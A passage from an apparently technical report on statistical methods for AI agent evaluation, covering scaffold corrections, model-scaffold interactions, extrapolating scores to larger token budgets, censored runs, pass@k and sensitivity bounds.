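Ge and colleagues report one test of the level. They held out 30 model-scaffold pairings on SWE-bench Verified, predicted each pairing's ability by adding the abilities of its model and scaffold, and compared the sum with the ability estimated from the full benchmark. The mean absolute error was 0.79 in log-odds. On a task that an agent solves half the time, an error of that size gives a prediction of 31% or 69%. The error in the total score will usually be smaller, because the same error changes the predicted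 success rate less on very easy and very hard tasks.

That is still a large error for a correction. In a separate fit to all four benchmarks, 59 of the 72 scaffolds have an estimated ability within 0.79 of zero. The prediction also saves little work. Starting with almost no information about the agent, Ge and colleagues reached the same accuracy by running about ten randomly chosen tasks. They say an average run of the full 500-task benchmark costs $350 to $500, so ten tasks would cost about $7 to $10 if the cost is proportional to the number of tasks.

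Another of their experiments shows that AUC depends little on the form of the correction. They tried other ways to combine the model's and scaffold's abilities and tested them on held-out task results from SWE-bench Verified. Adding the abilities gave an AUC of 0.939, while taking only the larger and taking only the smaller each gave 0.937. Yet an evaluator could get very different corrected scores from these rules. If only the larger ability counts, improving the scaffold does nothing until its ability exceeds the model's, whereas if only the smaller counts, improving it does nothing after that point.

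Ge and colleagues also tried giving each model its own sensitivity to scaffolds, and the AUC stayed at 0.939. This does not show that models are equally sensitive, because 46 of the 72 scaffolds in the four-benchmark fit occur only once. When a scaffold occurs once, its ability estimate can absorb whatever is unusual about its pairing with that model, so the pairing does not test whether model and scaffold abilities add. Ge and colleagues say they cannot accurately calibrate the abilities of these scaffolds, and note that scaffolds seen once with a strong model tend to receive high ones.

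Ge and colleagues also checked the additive fit against runs that share a scaffold. The developers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 ran every model under one scaffold, Terminus 2. Model abilities estimated from those runs alone correlate at 0.974 with the abilities from the additive fit to all the runs. However, the two sets of estimates were bound to be similar, because the full data include the Terminus 2 runs and have only about three scaffolds per model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of scaffolds may explain the high correlation.

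### When groups of models and scaffolds never meet

Even with unlimited tasks, an additive model can't produce a correction if the results fall into separate groups. Suppose models E and F have run only under scaffolds 1 and 2, while models G and H have run only under scaffolds 3 and 4. The table gives two sets of invented parameters. All tasks have difficulty zero, so an agent's log-odds is the sum of its two abilities.

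| | Original fit | Shifted fit |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of models E and F | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Ability of scaffolds 1 and 2 | 0 and 0.5 | −1 and −0.5 |
| Ability of models G and H | 0.5 and 1.5 | 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Ability of scaffolds 3 and 4 | −0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 |
| E under scaffold 1 (measured) | 50% | 50% |
| F under scaffold 2 (measured) | 82% | 82% |
| E under scaffold 4 (never run) | 62% | 82% |

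The shifted fit adds 1 to the abilities of E and F and subtracts 1 from the values for their scaffolds. Every sum within the group stays the same, so both fits match every measured score equally well. But their predictions for E under scaffold 4 differ by 20 points, and E ranks below G in the original fit but above it in the shifted one. Shifting by any other constant would fit the scores just as well. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, and running more tasks within either group does not fix it.

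Software will often return a single answer anyway, because priors favour some parameter values over others and so select one constant even when the data do not. If all the priors in this example were equally strong and centred on zero, they would shift E and F by −0.125, because that minimises the sum of the squares of the four abilities in their group. This shift is not evidence of how E would perform under scaffold 4. Hardy and colleagues similarly warn that hierarchical priors can produce estimates where support is weak, but "cannot supply empirical identification between disconnected components".

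The constant can also move between scaffold strength and task difficulty. If everyone who runs a benchmark uses the same scaffold, and nobody uses that scaffold elsewhere, a strong scaffold with hard tasks fits the results as well as a weak scaffold with easy tasks. The SWE-bench Pro and GSO results that Ge and colleagues used each come from a single scaffold. Such results can help separate the scaffold's strength from the tasks' difficulty only if the scaffold is also used on another benchmark.

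A single run linking the two groups, such as E under scaffold 4, would fix the constant, but every comparison between the groups would then depend on that pairing. If E worked unusually badly with scaffold 4, the fit would underestimate the abilities of both E and F relative to G and H. Some real leaderboards are not much better connected. Hardy and colleagues list 24 models, two scaffolds and 26 pairings for HAL's 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Only two of the models can have run under both scaffolds, so any estimate of the difference between the scaffolds comes from those two.

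### Interactions in a fully crossed design

Liu and Han ran each of their models under every scaffold, so their data can be used to separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Their results show that a correction can still fail. On their 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 81.8% under mini-SWE-agent and 83.6% under OpenCode, over two runs of each. Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.3% under mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek as the reference model, the four formulas predict that Qwen will score between 81.0% and 81.3% under OpenCode, but it scored 70.1%.

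The choice of formula changes this prediction by less than half a point, because the two models start from similar scores. The remaining error of about 11 points comes from the model-scaffold interaction. All four formulas assume that a scaffold that helps the reference model helps every model, so they can't predict the direction of the change for Qwen. The scaffold's effect also differed in direction between models in Starace's GAIA study, where four models did better under planner-then-executor than under ReAct, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse.

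Some pairs of scaffolds may still allow a common correction. Liu and Han tested whether the difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent varied across four models, and found no statistically significant variation (p = 0.06). The average difference was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. For models like these four, it seems reasonable to move a score between the two scaffolds without correction. But the p-value is close to the usual threshold, so an individual model's scores on the two scaffolds may well differ by a few points. For both comparisons with OpenCode, the test clearly rejected a common difference across models.

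Interactions may become more important as developers train models for particular scaffolds. Liu and Han cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records of one scaffold's runs lost up to 29 points when run on another, while the base models' scores varied far less. Ge and colleagues also warn that their additive split may stop holding as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

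### An almost perfect fit with little left to test

The most impressive evidence for additive corrections seems to come from the SWE-bench leaderboard. Liu and colleagues fitted this formula to the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

score = constant + scaffold effect + model effect.

This is the fixed-points correction, estimated for all the scaffolds together. The fit used a connected set of 20 model-scaffold pairings, with ten scaffolds and seven models. It accounted for 98.9% of the variation in the scores (R-squared = 0.989).

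But the formula is fitted to only 20 scores. It has one constant, nine free scaffold effects and six free model effects, because one scaffold and one model serve as the zero points. Those 16 parameters leave only four degrees of freedom for checking the fit. With that many parameters, the formula would reach an R-squared of about 0.79 on average even if the 20 scores were random numbers. The usual adjustment for the number of parameters lowers the reported figure from 0.989 to about 0.95. That is still high, but it measures the fit to pairings already tested, while a correction has to predict the score of an untested pairing.

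Liu and colleagues' interaction tests show that the additive formula can fit known scores much more closely than it predicts a missing one. The gap between the epam-ai-run and Agentless scaffolds differed by 15.1 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. If an evaluator fits the formula to just those four scores, the fit spreads the discrepancy evenly and misses each score by only 3.8 points. If the evaluator uses the formula to predict one score from the other three, the prediction is wrong by the full 15.1 points.

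A scaffold's advantage sometimes shrinks only because the stronger model is closer to 100%, and a different scale, such as log-odds, could remove that kind of interaction. But switching to log-odds would account for only part of the drop in epam-ai-run's lead over SWE-agent, from 19 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 10 with Claude 4 Sonnet. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two scaffolds averaged 52.6% and 33.6%, a gap of about 0.79 in log-odds. With Claude 4 Sonnet, the gap is at most about 0.54, because no entry on the leaderboard scored above 79.2% and Claude 4 Sonnet presumably did no worse than its predecessor.

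Converting scores to log-odds can't remove a reversal, because a scaffold that scores higher in percentage points also scores higher in log-odds, or on any other scale that keeps scores in order. Besides the reversal with Agentless, Liu and colleagues found one between epam-ai-run and AutoCodeRover, where the gap changed by 83 tasks, or 16.6 percentage points. They conclude that a fixed scaffold correction cannot recover a model ranking from these submissions.

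Leaderboard submissions reflect uneven effort, which weakens both this evidence for interactions and the additive fit. Liu and colleagues use the fit only to show that scaffolds and models have effects of similar size, with fitted ranges of 37.6 and 47.9 points, and do not present it as a validated correction.

Additivity can be tested properly with more data and fewer parameters. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) ran an eight-billion-parameter model on questions from the HotpotQA benchmark with all 32 on/off combinations of five scaffold components. An additive formula with six parameters had an R-squared of 0.916, which fell only to 0.872 when each combination was predicted from the other 31. Adding a term for every pair of components improved the fit to 0.937 but reduced the R-squared for predicting left-out combinations to 0.748.

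So additive formulas can work, and adding interaction terms can make predictions worse when there is too little data to estimate them. But all 32 combinations used the same model, so the experiment supports adding up the effects of a scaffold's components only for that model. It does not test whether another model would gain as much from them.

### Rankings and scores under a new scaffold

If every model ran under the same scaffold, the four formulas can change the scores but not the ranking, because each gives a higher corrected score to the model with the higher observed score. A correction can change the ranking only when the models ran under different scaffolds, as they do on most public leaderboards.

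Some evidence suggests that rankings survive a change of scaffold better than scores do. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (March 2026) tried to predict agents' full benchmark scores from a subset of the tasks. In the relevant test, it left out the agents with one scaffold, used the other agents to choose the tasks and fit the prediction formula, then applied both to the agents it had left out. The table gives the results for the best of several task-selection methods on each benchmark, averaged across benchmarks.

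| What the test left out | Rank correlation | R-squared for scores |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| One scaffold at a time | 0.92 | 0.65 |

The rankings were almost as accurate when the scaffold was new, with about 90% of pairs of agents still in the right order, but the score predictions became much worse. On the web-navigation benchmark Online Mind2Web, the predictions had a negative R-squared, meaning that predicting the average score for every agent would have been more accurate.

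Predictions can rank agents correctly and still get their scores wrong. If three agents have predicted scores of 20%, 40% and 60% but real scores of 35%, 45% and 55%, the order is perfect, but the R-squared is −0.38. A new scaffold can stretch, compress or shift the whole set of scores without changing their order. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* suggests that this is roughly what happens, perhaps because a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one, or because few scaffolds are closely tailored to particular models. Its data do not distinguish between these explanations.

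The test measured only whether a subset of tasks could stand in for the full benchmark. Each agent had already run the subset under its own scaffold, so if a scaffold suited a model badly, the model's results on the subset would already reflect that. An evaluator has no such results when ranking agents under a scaffold they have never used, and the finding does not cover that case. Each benchmark also had only two scaffolds, except Terminal-Bench 2.0, which had 23.

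Hardy and colleagues address the evaluator's problem more directly with a measure they call inter-scaffold reliability, which estimates how closely two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree on the relative standing of the same models on the same tasks. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means that results under one scaffold barely help predict the models' order under the other. Their central estimates range from 0.151 to 0.852, depending on the benchmark.

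At the upper end of that range, an evaluator can reasonably expect clearly separated models to stay in the same order when the scaffold changes, even without a reliable way to correct their scores. At the lower end, the evaluator needs to measure the ranking again under the new scaffold. To find out which applies, the evaluator has to run several models on that benchmark under at least two scaffolds.

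## Extrapolating to larger inference budgets

Evaluators have no direct evidence of how a model would use a better scaffold that they haven't tested. Inference budgets are easier to study because a ten-million-token run also shows what the model had achieved after one million tokens. One set of long runs can therefore provide scores for every budget up to the evaluator's limit. Beyond that limit, the evaluator has to extrapolate, and the runs cut short by the limit make this harder.

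### From a single score to a curve

Suppose five runs attempt the same task. Three succeed, after 400,000, 900,000 and 3 million tokens, and two reach the limit of 10 million tokens without succeeding. The success rate is 40% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 60% at 3 million, and still 60% at 10 million.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, drew such curves in a June 2026 study for the UK AI Security Institute. For run i, let sᵢ be the final score, which on most of their benchmarks is 1 if any submitted answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Let κᵢ be the number of tokens the run had used when it first reached that score. The curve for one run, and the average curve for N runs, are

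Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

S(t) = (S₁(t) + S₂(t) + … + S_N(t)) / N.

They also estimate how fast the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the cap:

g = (S(cap) − S(cap/2)) / log₁₀(2).

Dividing the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀(2), which is about 0.30, gives g, the gain per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as levelling off if g is below one percentage point, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points.

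With few tasks, a single run can determine whether a curve passes this test. Their FrontierMath set has 12 tasks with five runs each, or 60 runs for each model and condition. One success in the last doubling of the budget raises the score by 1.7 percentage points and makes g about 5.5.

Using a long run to estimate performance at a smaller budget also assumes that the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit. That may not hold if the agent knows its limit. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports runs with and without a notice to the agent about its budget. Without the notice, 10 of 24 runs hit the cap, and four of the 24 were cut off after saving a passing solution. With the notice, 2 of 16 runs hit the cap, and neither had saved a passing solution.

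### What the AI Security Institute found

The study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks. Six models attempted all five main benchmarks, with five runs per task in each of two conditions. After each submission, the model learned whether its answer was correct in one condition and received only an acknowledgement in the other. The remaining two benchmarks use earlier cybersecurity data, collected only with feedback. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent must break into a system and retrieve a hidden string. Five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

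All the main runs used the same simple ReAct scaffold. It replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary when the history grew long and let the model submit up to 999 answers. A repetition rule ended a run if a separate language model judged three or more consecutive answers equivalent.

The table gives the average gain from raising the budget from the typical level in published evaluations to the cap in this study. Where the typical level is a range, the gain is measured from its upper end. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

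| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (clinical conversations) | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

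Terminal-Bench and HealthBench have very different curves, although both gains look negligible. The HealthBench score hardly moved even though the budget grew more than 600-fold. The Terminal-Bench budget grew by only 37%, so a gain of 1.3 points implies a slope nearly as steep as FrontierMath's. This slope estimate is rough because McFadyen and colleagues had to convert a time limit into tokens to get the typical budget, but it agrees with their slope measure, which shows all six models' scores still rising on Terminal-Bench at the cap.

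The average gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are also uncertain, since the study's margins of ±11.0 and ±10.4 points are almost as large as the gains. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, which affects any trend measured at a fixed budget.

On the capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. With 355 runs per model, a single run that first succeeded between 25 and 50 million tokens gives a slope just under one point, so each model must have had at least two. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still improving at the cap. The oldest and the newest had levelled off, probably because the oldest could get no further and the newest had already completed most of the attack.

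McFadyen and colleagues do not extrapolate their curves beyond the caps. They describe their results as a lower bound on what simple methods can elicit, since a different scaffold might make better use of the same tokens.

### Runs that a limit cut short

When a run reaches its token limit without succeeding, the evaluator learns only that success would have taken more tokens. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Medical researchers have the same problem when a patient is still alive at the end of a trial, because they know only that the patient's survival time is longer than the trial.

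A run that used up a million tokens without succeeding is a failure if the target is the score within one million tokens, but its outcome is unknown if the target is the score at ten million. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) works out how to judge an agent's stated confidence when some of its runs are censored. The exact method gives each unfinished run a weight equal to its probability of eventual success. The paper calls setting that weight to zero a "pessimistic" approximation.

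The approximation can matter a lot. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) varied the step and token limits for the model nemotron-3-ultra on a set of 30 problems. Over 18 passes through the set, the model failed 71 times, and in 59 of those cases a limit had stopped it.

Those 59 runs would not necessarily have succeeded with higher limits. In the first pass under the baseline limits, the model solved 21 problems, fewer than under any other setting, which suggested that the limits were reducing its score. But two repeats under the same limits each solved 27. Most of the apparent budget effect was ordinary variation between runs, although the repeats ran on a different computing cluster, which may have contributed.

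Other evaluators have found runs that hit the token limit but would have gained little from a higher one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated success rates at many token limits. One of its two models regularly ran out of tokens, but a much larger budget brought almost no improvement on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), 21 of 60 runs used up their five-million-token budget, and reruns of those 21 showed that poor budget tracking explained only some of the weak results. The agents ended the other 39 runs voluntarily. In one case, the agent wrongly concluded that its workload had 49 items rather than millions and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left, so a larger budget would not have helped.

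### Survival analysis and false plateaus

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with censored times. Its standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses the success rate at each time a run succeeds, calculated among the runs still in progress. A censored run therefore counts until it stops and is excluded afterwards. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applied this method to agent episodes with a limit of 20 steps, but the event it measured was the agent's first "claim", which ended the episode, rather than success at a task.

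If every run either succeeds or reaches the same cap, the Kaplan–Meier estimate equals the share of runs that succeed. It also ends at the cap, so it can't replace an assumption about larger budgets. The two methods differ when runs stop at different points. In another invented example, four of ten runs succeed within the first million tokens, and a repetition rule then stops three others. The last three continue to ten million tokens, and one of them succeeds.

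The simple share is five out of ten, or 50%, which assumes that none of the three stopped runs would have succeeded. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is 60%, because it assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the three that continued, or one time in three. The truth is probably in between, because the rule stopped runs that looked stuck.

Raghu and colleagues state that the Kaplan–Meier estimate requires, for a given task, that the point at which a run is cut off be unrelated to when its outcome would have been settled. A fixed token cap meets this condition, but a monitor that stops runs because they seem likely to fail does not. A rule that stops runs for repetition violates it in much the same way.

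This affects how to read the plateaus in the AI Security Institute's study. In the condition without feedback, the repetition rule ended every HealthBench run, 98% of runs on Humanity's Last Exam, 94% on FrontierMath and 92% on SWE-Bench Pro. (Some of these runs had already submitted a correct answer but continued because the model could not tell it was correct.) Terminal-Bench was the only benchmark where a substantial share of runs, 34%, exhausted the token budget. No HealthBench run in that condition lasted ten million tokens, so the flat HealthBench curve does not show that models worked that long without improving.

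A higher token cap would not change runs that the repetition rule ends, so the plateau is a sensible forecast for someone who plans to use the same protocol. But it could be far too low for an actor who would respond to repetition by changing the prompt or restarting the model. Limits on turns or elapsed time can flatten a curve in the same way. Before extrapolating, an evaluator should count how many unsuccessful runs ended because of the token cap and how many ended for other reasons.

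Another option is to continue some of the stopped runs, chosen at random. Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) do this in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, where they predict, before each task, an upper bound on the number of interactions an agent will need. They found that counting every stopped run as a miss, meaning a run that exceeds its bound, makes the bounds too loose, whereas ignoring the hidden misses makes them too tight. Their program sets the probability of continuing each run, so it can weight the results to compensate for the runs it doesn't continue. If it continues a run with probability one-quarter, a miss in that run counts four times.

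They aim to predict the effort for individual tasks, but the same weighting would work for a benchmark score. Suppose 40 of 100 runs succeed within one million tokens, and the evaluator continues a random 15 of the other 60 to ten million. If three of the 15 succeed, the best estimate is that 12 of the 60 would have succeeded, which gives a score of 52% at ten million tokens. The uncertainty is large with only 15 continued runs, but the estimate requires no assumption about the shape of the curve.

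### Five continuations of one curve

Beyond some inference budget, evaluators can't afford longer runs and can only extend the curve of scores by assuming how it continues. Suppose a model scores 40% at one million tokens and 46% at ten million. The table extends these hypothetical scores in five ways.

| Assumption about each further tenfold increase | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
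| Adds the same number of points | 52% | 58% |
| Adds the same amount in log-odds | 52.1% | 58.2% |
| Removes the same share of the remaining failures | 51.4% | 56.3% |
| Adds half as much as the one before | 49% | 50.5% |
| Adds nothing | 46% | 46% |

The first three assumptions apply the scaffold corrections to inference budgets, by adding a fixed number of points, shifting the log-odds or closing a fixed share of the distance to 100%. They give similar estimates here because the scores are close to 50% and the gains are small. Whether the gains continue, and whether they shrink, matters more. If each gain is half the previous one, the score can never pass 52%, however large the budget, while equal log-odds gains eventually bring it close to 100%.

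All five rules fit the two measured scores exactly, and a third measurement between them would barely help tell the rules apart. At about 3.2 million tokens, halfway between the two budgets on a logarithmic scale, equal gains predict a score of 43.0%, and gains that shrink smoothly at the halving rate predict 43.5%. The difference is only two or three successes in 500 runs, but at a billion tokens the same two assumptions give predictions 7.5 percentage points apart.

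The slope at the cap is more informative. In the last doubling, from five to ten million tokens, an evaluator would expect nine new successes in 500 runs if every doubling brings equal gains, seven if the gains halve each time, and none if the curve has already levelled off. The evaluator could often rule out a plateau on this evidence, but could rarely tell equal gains from halving ones.

A score that stays flat over the last doubling of the budget may still rise at larger budgets. If the unsolved tasks each need at least 30 million tokens, the score will not change between five and ten million, but it may rise sharply once the budget is large enough. A smooth formula does not allow for such a jump. The safest way to choose between the rules is to run a sample of tasks at the larger budget. If that isn't possible, it seems reasonable to trust an extrapolation over one tenfold increase more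 than one over two, and to report both the equal-gains and the plateau figures.

### Longer runs or fresh starts

A curve can flatten for different reasons, and the reason affects how an actor should spend extra tokens. Each run may become less productive as it goes on, perhaps because the model keeps returning to a mistaken idea. Or each run's chance of success per million tokens may stay constant, while the easy tasks are solved early and leave mostly hard ones. Suppose half of the tasks have a 50% chance of being solved in each million tokens and the other half have a 5% chance. In the first million tokens, 27.5% of the runs succeed. In the tenth million, only about 5% of the remaining runs succeed, although no run's chance of success has fallen.

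If runs get stuck, restarting works better than continuing. If the chance of success per token is constant, ten runs of ten million tokens do as well as one run of 100 million. If the model builds on its earlier work, one long run works better. The averaged curve can look the same in all three cases.

The same ambiguity has complicated the analysis of METR's time horizons, where the horizontal axis is the time a human needs for the task rather than the number of tokens. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that METR's data fit a constant risk of failure for each minute of human working time. Ord noted that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could make a constant risk appear to fall. Later analyses, including one of his own, concluded that the risk does fall as a task goes on.

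*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the curves cannot support this conclusion. When a fitted curve declines gradually enough, a constant, falling or rising risk within each task could have produced it. Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish these possibilities because they reveal how much the tasks differ in difficulty. In one release of METR's data, this evidence counts against a falling risk for all five frontier models, but only under assumptions that cannot be verified from the data. In the later release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

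Zhao's results do not carry over directly to token curves. But evaluators who run every task five times, as the AI Security Institute did, can compare long runs with fresh starts on their own data. McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison by splitting a fixed total budget among ten independent runs and counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average score rose from 41.7% for one long run to 60.6% for ten short ones. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse with the split budget.

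Whether ten short runs outscored one long run also depended on the total budget. The short runs overtook the long run at about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Below those budgets, each short run ended before the model had made enough progress. A forecast of "the score at 100 million tokens" is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator also specifies how the tokens are divided among runs.

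### Repeated sampling

If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average, across its tasks, of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It depends on how the single-attempt success rate varies between tasks, which the overall single-attempt score doesn't show. A model that scores 30% might have a 30% chance on every task, and ten independent attempts would then solve about 97% of them. Or it might always solve 30% of the tasks and never solve the rest, and ten attempts would leave the score at 30%.

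By the same calculation, the model that scored 46% at ten million tokens could solve anywhere from 46% to 99.8% of tasks in ten independent runs at that budget, which use up to 100 million tokens per task. The single-run extrapolations in the table range only from 46% to 52%.

Making several attempts per task narrows the range, but pass@k at large k depends on tasks that the model almost never solves. Suppose ten attempts at each of 100 tasks produce at least one success on 60 tasks and none on the other 40. If those 40 tasks are impossible for the model, pass@1000 is 60%. If the model instead has a 0.1% chance of solving each of them per attempt, all 400 attempts would still fail 67% of the time, so the data are consistent with this possibility too. At that rate, a thousand attempts per task would solve about 25 of the 40 on average, and pass@1000 would be about 85%.

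*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves this dependence, and *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) gives a version of the theorem for the share of tasks that remain unsolved. If the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of tasks unsolved after k attempts shrinks in proportion to k^(−b) for large k. Ten times as many attempts then cut the unsolved share by about half if b = 0.3 and by nine-tenths if b = 1. If very small success rates are extremely rare, the unsolved share falls faster than any such power. An evaluator who extrapolates pass@k is therefore making an assumption about the hardest tasks, explicitly or implicitly.

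*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024) helped establish this line of research. Brown and others extrapolated by fitting a straight line to success rates on logarithmic scales. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) tested that method against two alternatives on programming problems, mathematics problems and attempts to get harmful answers from models. They had 10,000 recorded attempts per problem, so they could make predictions from a small part of the data and check them against the rest.

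The straight-line fit did worst and often predicted success rates above 100%. It treats pass@1, pass@2 and so on as separate observations, although they all come from the same attempts, and it may fit a part of the curve that has not yet reached its long-run shape. An older method consistently underestimated pass@k for large k. It sorts the estimated success rates into bins and fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

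Kazdan and colleagues' method also assumes a beta distribution, but fits it directly to the number of successes and attempts on each problem. A problem with no successes in 1,000 attempts therefore counts as much stronger evidence of difficulty than one with none in ten. This method gave the most accurate predictions across the models and datasets. Some of the improvement may have come from the data rather than the formula, because the new method concentrated its attempts on the hardest problems while the other two spread theirs evenly.

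A good fit on these datasets does not guarantee one elsewhere. Kazdan and colleagues point out that a real benchmark's success rates may not follow a beta distribution, and that even unlimited attempts would not remove the resulting error. They could not measure success rates below about one in 10,000. AI companies may need predictions for several orders of magnitude more attempts than the test covered.

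The number of attempts until a rare harmful output appears can be treated as a survival time. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) takes this approach, with observations censored at the sampling budget. If a model gives no unsafe answer in 1,000 samples, its waiting time is more than 1,000, and its risk could be small or zero.

### Telling the model whether it was right

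The pass@k formula applies only if every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, p. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude methods in which a model learns from earlier attempts, such as repairing code after a failed test. Feedback changes the model's chance of success on later attempts, so p no longer has a single value for each task.

Feedback can affect how much a model gains from submitting further answers. In the AI Security Institute's tests on Humanity's Last Exam, further answers raised the score by 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but by only 9.3 points when it did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. On the other three main benchmarks, gains were also larger with feedback, but McFadyen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

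Feedback helps partly because it reveals information about the answer. A model that is told when each guess is wrong will get a four-option question right by its fourth attempt, even if it knows nothing about the subject. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam for this reason. On open questions, feedback mainly keeps the model looking when it would otherwise have settled on a wrong answer.

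A curve measured with feedback estimates the score of an actor who can check answers. That is realistic for a programmer with good tests or a mathematician who verifies proofs with software. An attacker can also often see whether a break-in worked. But someone who asks an expert question because they don't know the answer cannot tell the model when it is wrong. Extrapolating the feedback curve would overestimate what that person could get from a larger budget.

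Even in the condition without feedback, the curve counts a run as successful if any of its answers was correct. A user would still have to pick out that answer, as with pass@k. McFadyen and colleagues also scored these runs by their first or last answer alone, which is closer to ordinary use. This lowered success rates on most benchmarks, most of all on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. It did not lower success rates on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

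## Sensitivity analysis: bounds, scenarios and tipping points

An evaluator who has several plausible corrections and no good way to choose between them can do a sensitivity analysis, recomputing the estimate under a range of assumptions to see how much it changes. Sometimes every reasonable assumption leads to the same decision. If not, the evaluator at least learns which assumption the decision depends on.

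### Bounds from the weakest assumptions

Suppose the target is the score of an actor who can try many arrangements of scaffold, prompt and budget and keep whichever works best. Extra options can't lower this actor's score, because the actor can ignore them. The actor can therefore reach at least the true score of the best arrangement the evaluator tested, meaning its average over unlimited tasks and runs. Model A, the invented example from earlier, scores 30% under the simple scaffold and 50% under the staged one, both at one million tokens. If these are true scores, the actor can reach at least 50%. Some untested arrangement might reach 100%, so the range is 50% to 100%.

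The lower bound depends on how freely the actor can choose a scaffold. A new scaffold can easily do worse than the old one, as OpenCode did with Qwen3.8-27B, so a forecast for one untested scaffold starts from a range of 0% to 100%.

The same method gives bounds for an average. Suppose the target is Model A's average score over both scaffolds and both token budgets (one million and ten million). Two of the four scores are missing. If both were 0%, the average would be 20%, and if both were 100%, it would be 70%. The range is 50 points wide because half of the scores are missing.

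Statisticians and economists call this partial identification. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) defines a quantity as partially identified if the distribution of the observed data is compatible with more than one value of it. According to the book, Cochran used worst-case bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers, but gave them up because they were often too wide to be useful. The economist Charles Manski later built a research programme on them. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) traces the simplest version of these bounds to a 1989 paper by Manski. It also gives the general rule, illustrated by Model A, that with no assumptions about the missing outcomes, the range for a proportion is as wide as the share of outcomes that is missing.

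The evaluator can narrow the range by making stronger assumptions, but this makes the result less credible. Manski calls this the Law of Decreasing Credibility in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*. Better data can ease the trade-off, though he doubts that they can remove it.

### Narrowing the range

In another invented example, Model X scores 30% under the simple scaffold and has never run under the staged one. Two other models have run under both, and Model W went from 20% to 38% and Model Y from 35% to 50%. The table adds one assumption at a time about the score an actor with both scaffolds could get from Model X.

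| Assumption added | Range for Model X |
|---|---|
| The actor uses the better scaffold | 30% to 100% |
| The staged scaffold adds at most 30 points | 30% to 60% |
| Both scaffolds rank the models in the same order | 38% to 50% |
| No two models' gains differ by more than five points | 43% to 50% |

The third assumption is that the models rank in the same order under both scaffolds. Model X scored between W and Y under the simple scaffold, so it must score between W's 38% and Y's 50% under the staged one. The fourth assumption limits how much the gain from the staged scaffold varies between models. W gained 18 points and Y gained 15, so X is assumed to gain between 13 and 20 points.

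The data rule out the assumption that gains differ between models by no more than two points, because the gains for W and Y differ by three. However, if two models had similar gains, that would not show that a third model's gain would be similar too.

Real results give reason to doubt all three of the added assumptions. A 30-point maximum would have been far too low for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where changing the scaffold at low effort added 80 points. The other two can be tested on Starace's GAIA results by treating Claude Opus 4.7's planner-actor-rater score as missing. Under ReAct, Opus ranked between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. If that order also holds under planner-actor-rater, the missing Level 2 score must lie between the other two models' scores. When faulted runs count as failures, that range is 62% to 75%, and it contains the real score of 70%. When faulted runs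 are excluded, the range narrows to 74% to 75%, but the real score was 84%.

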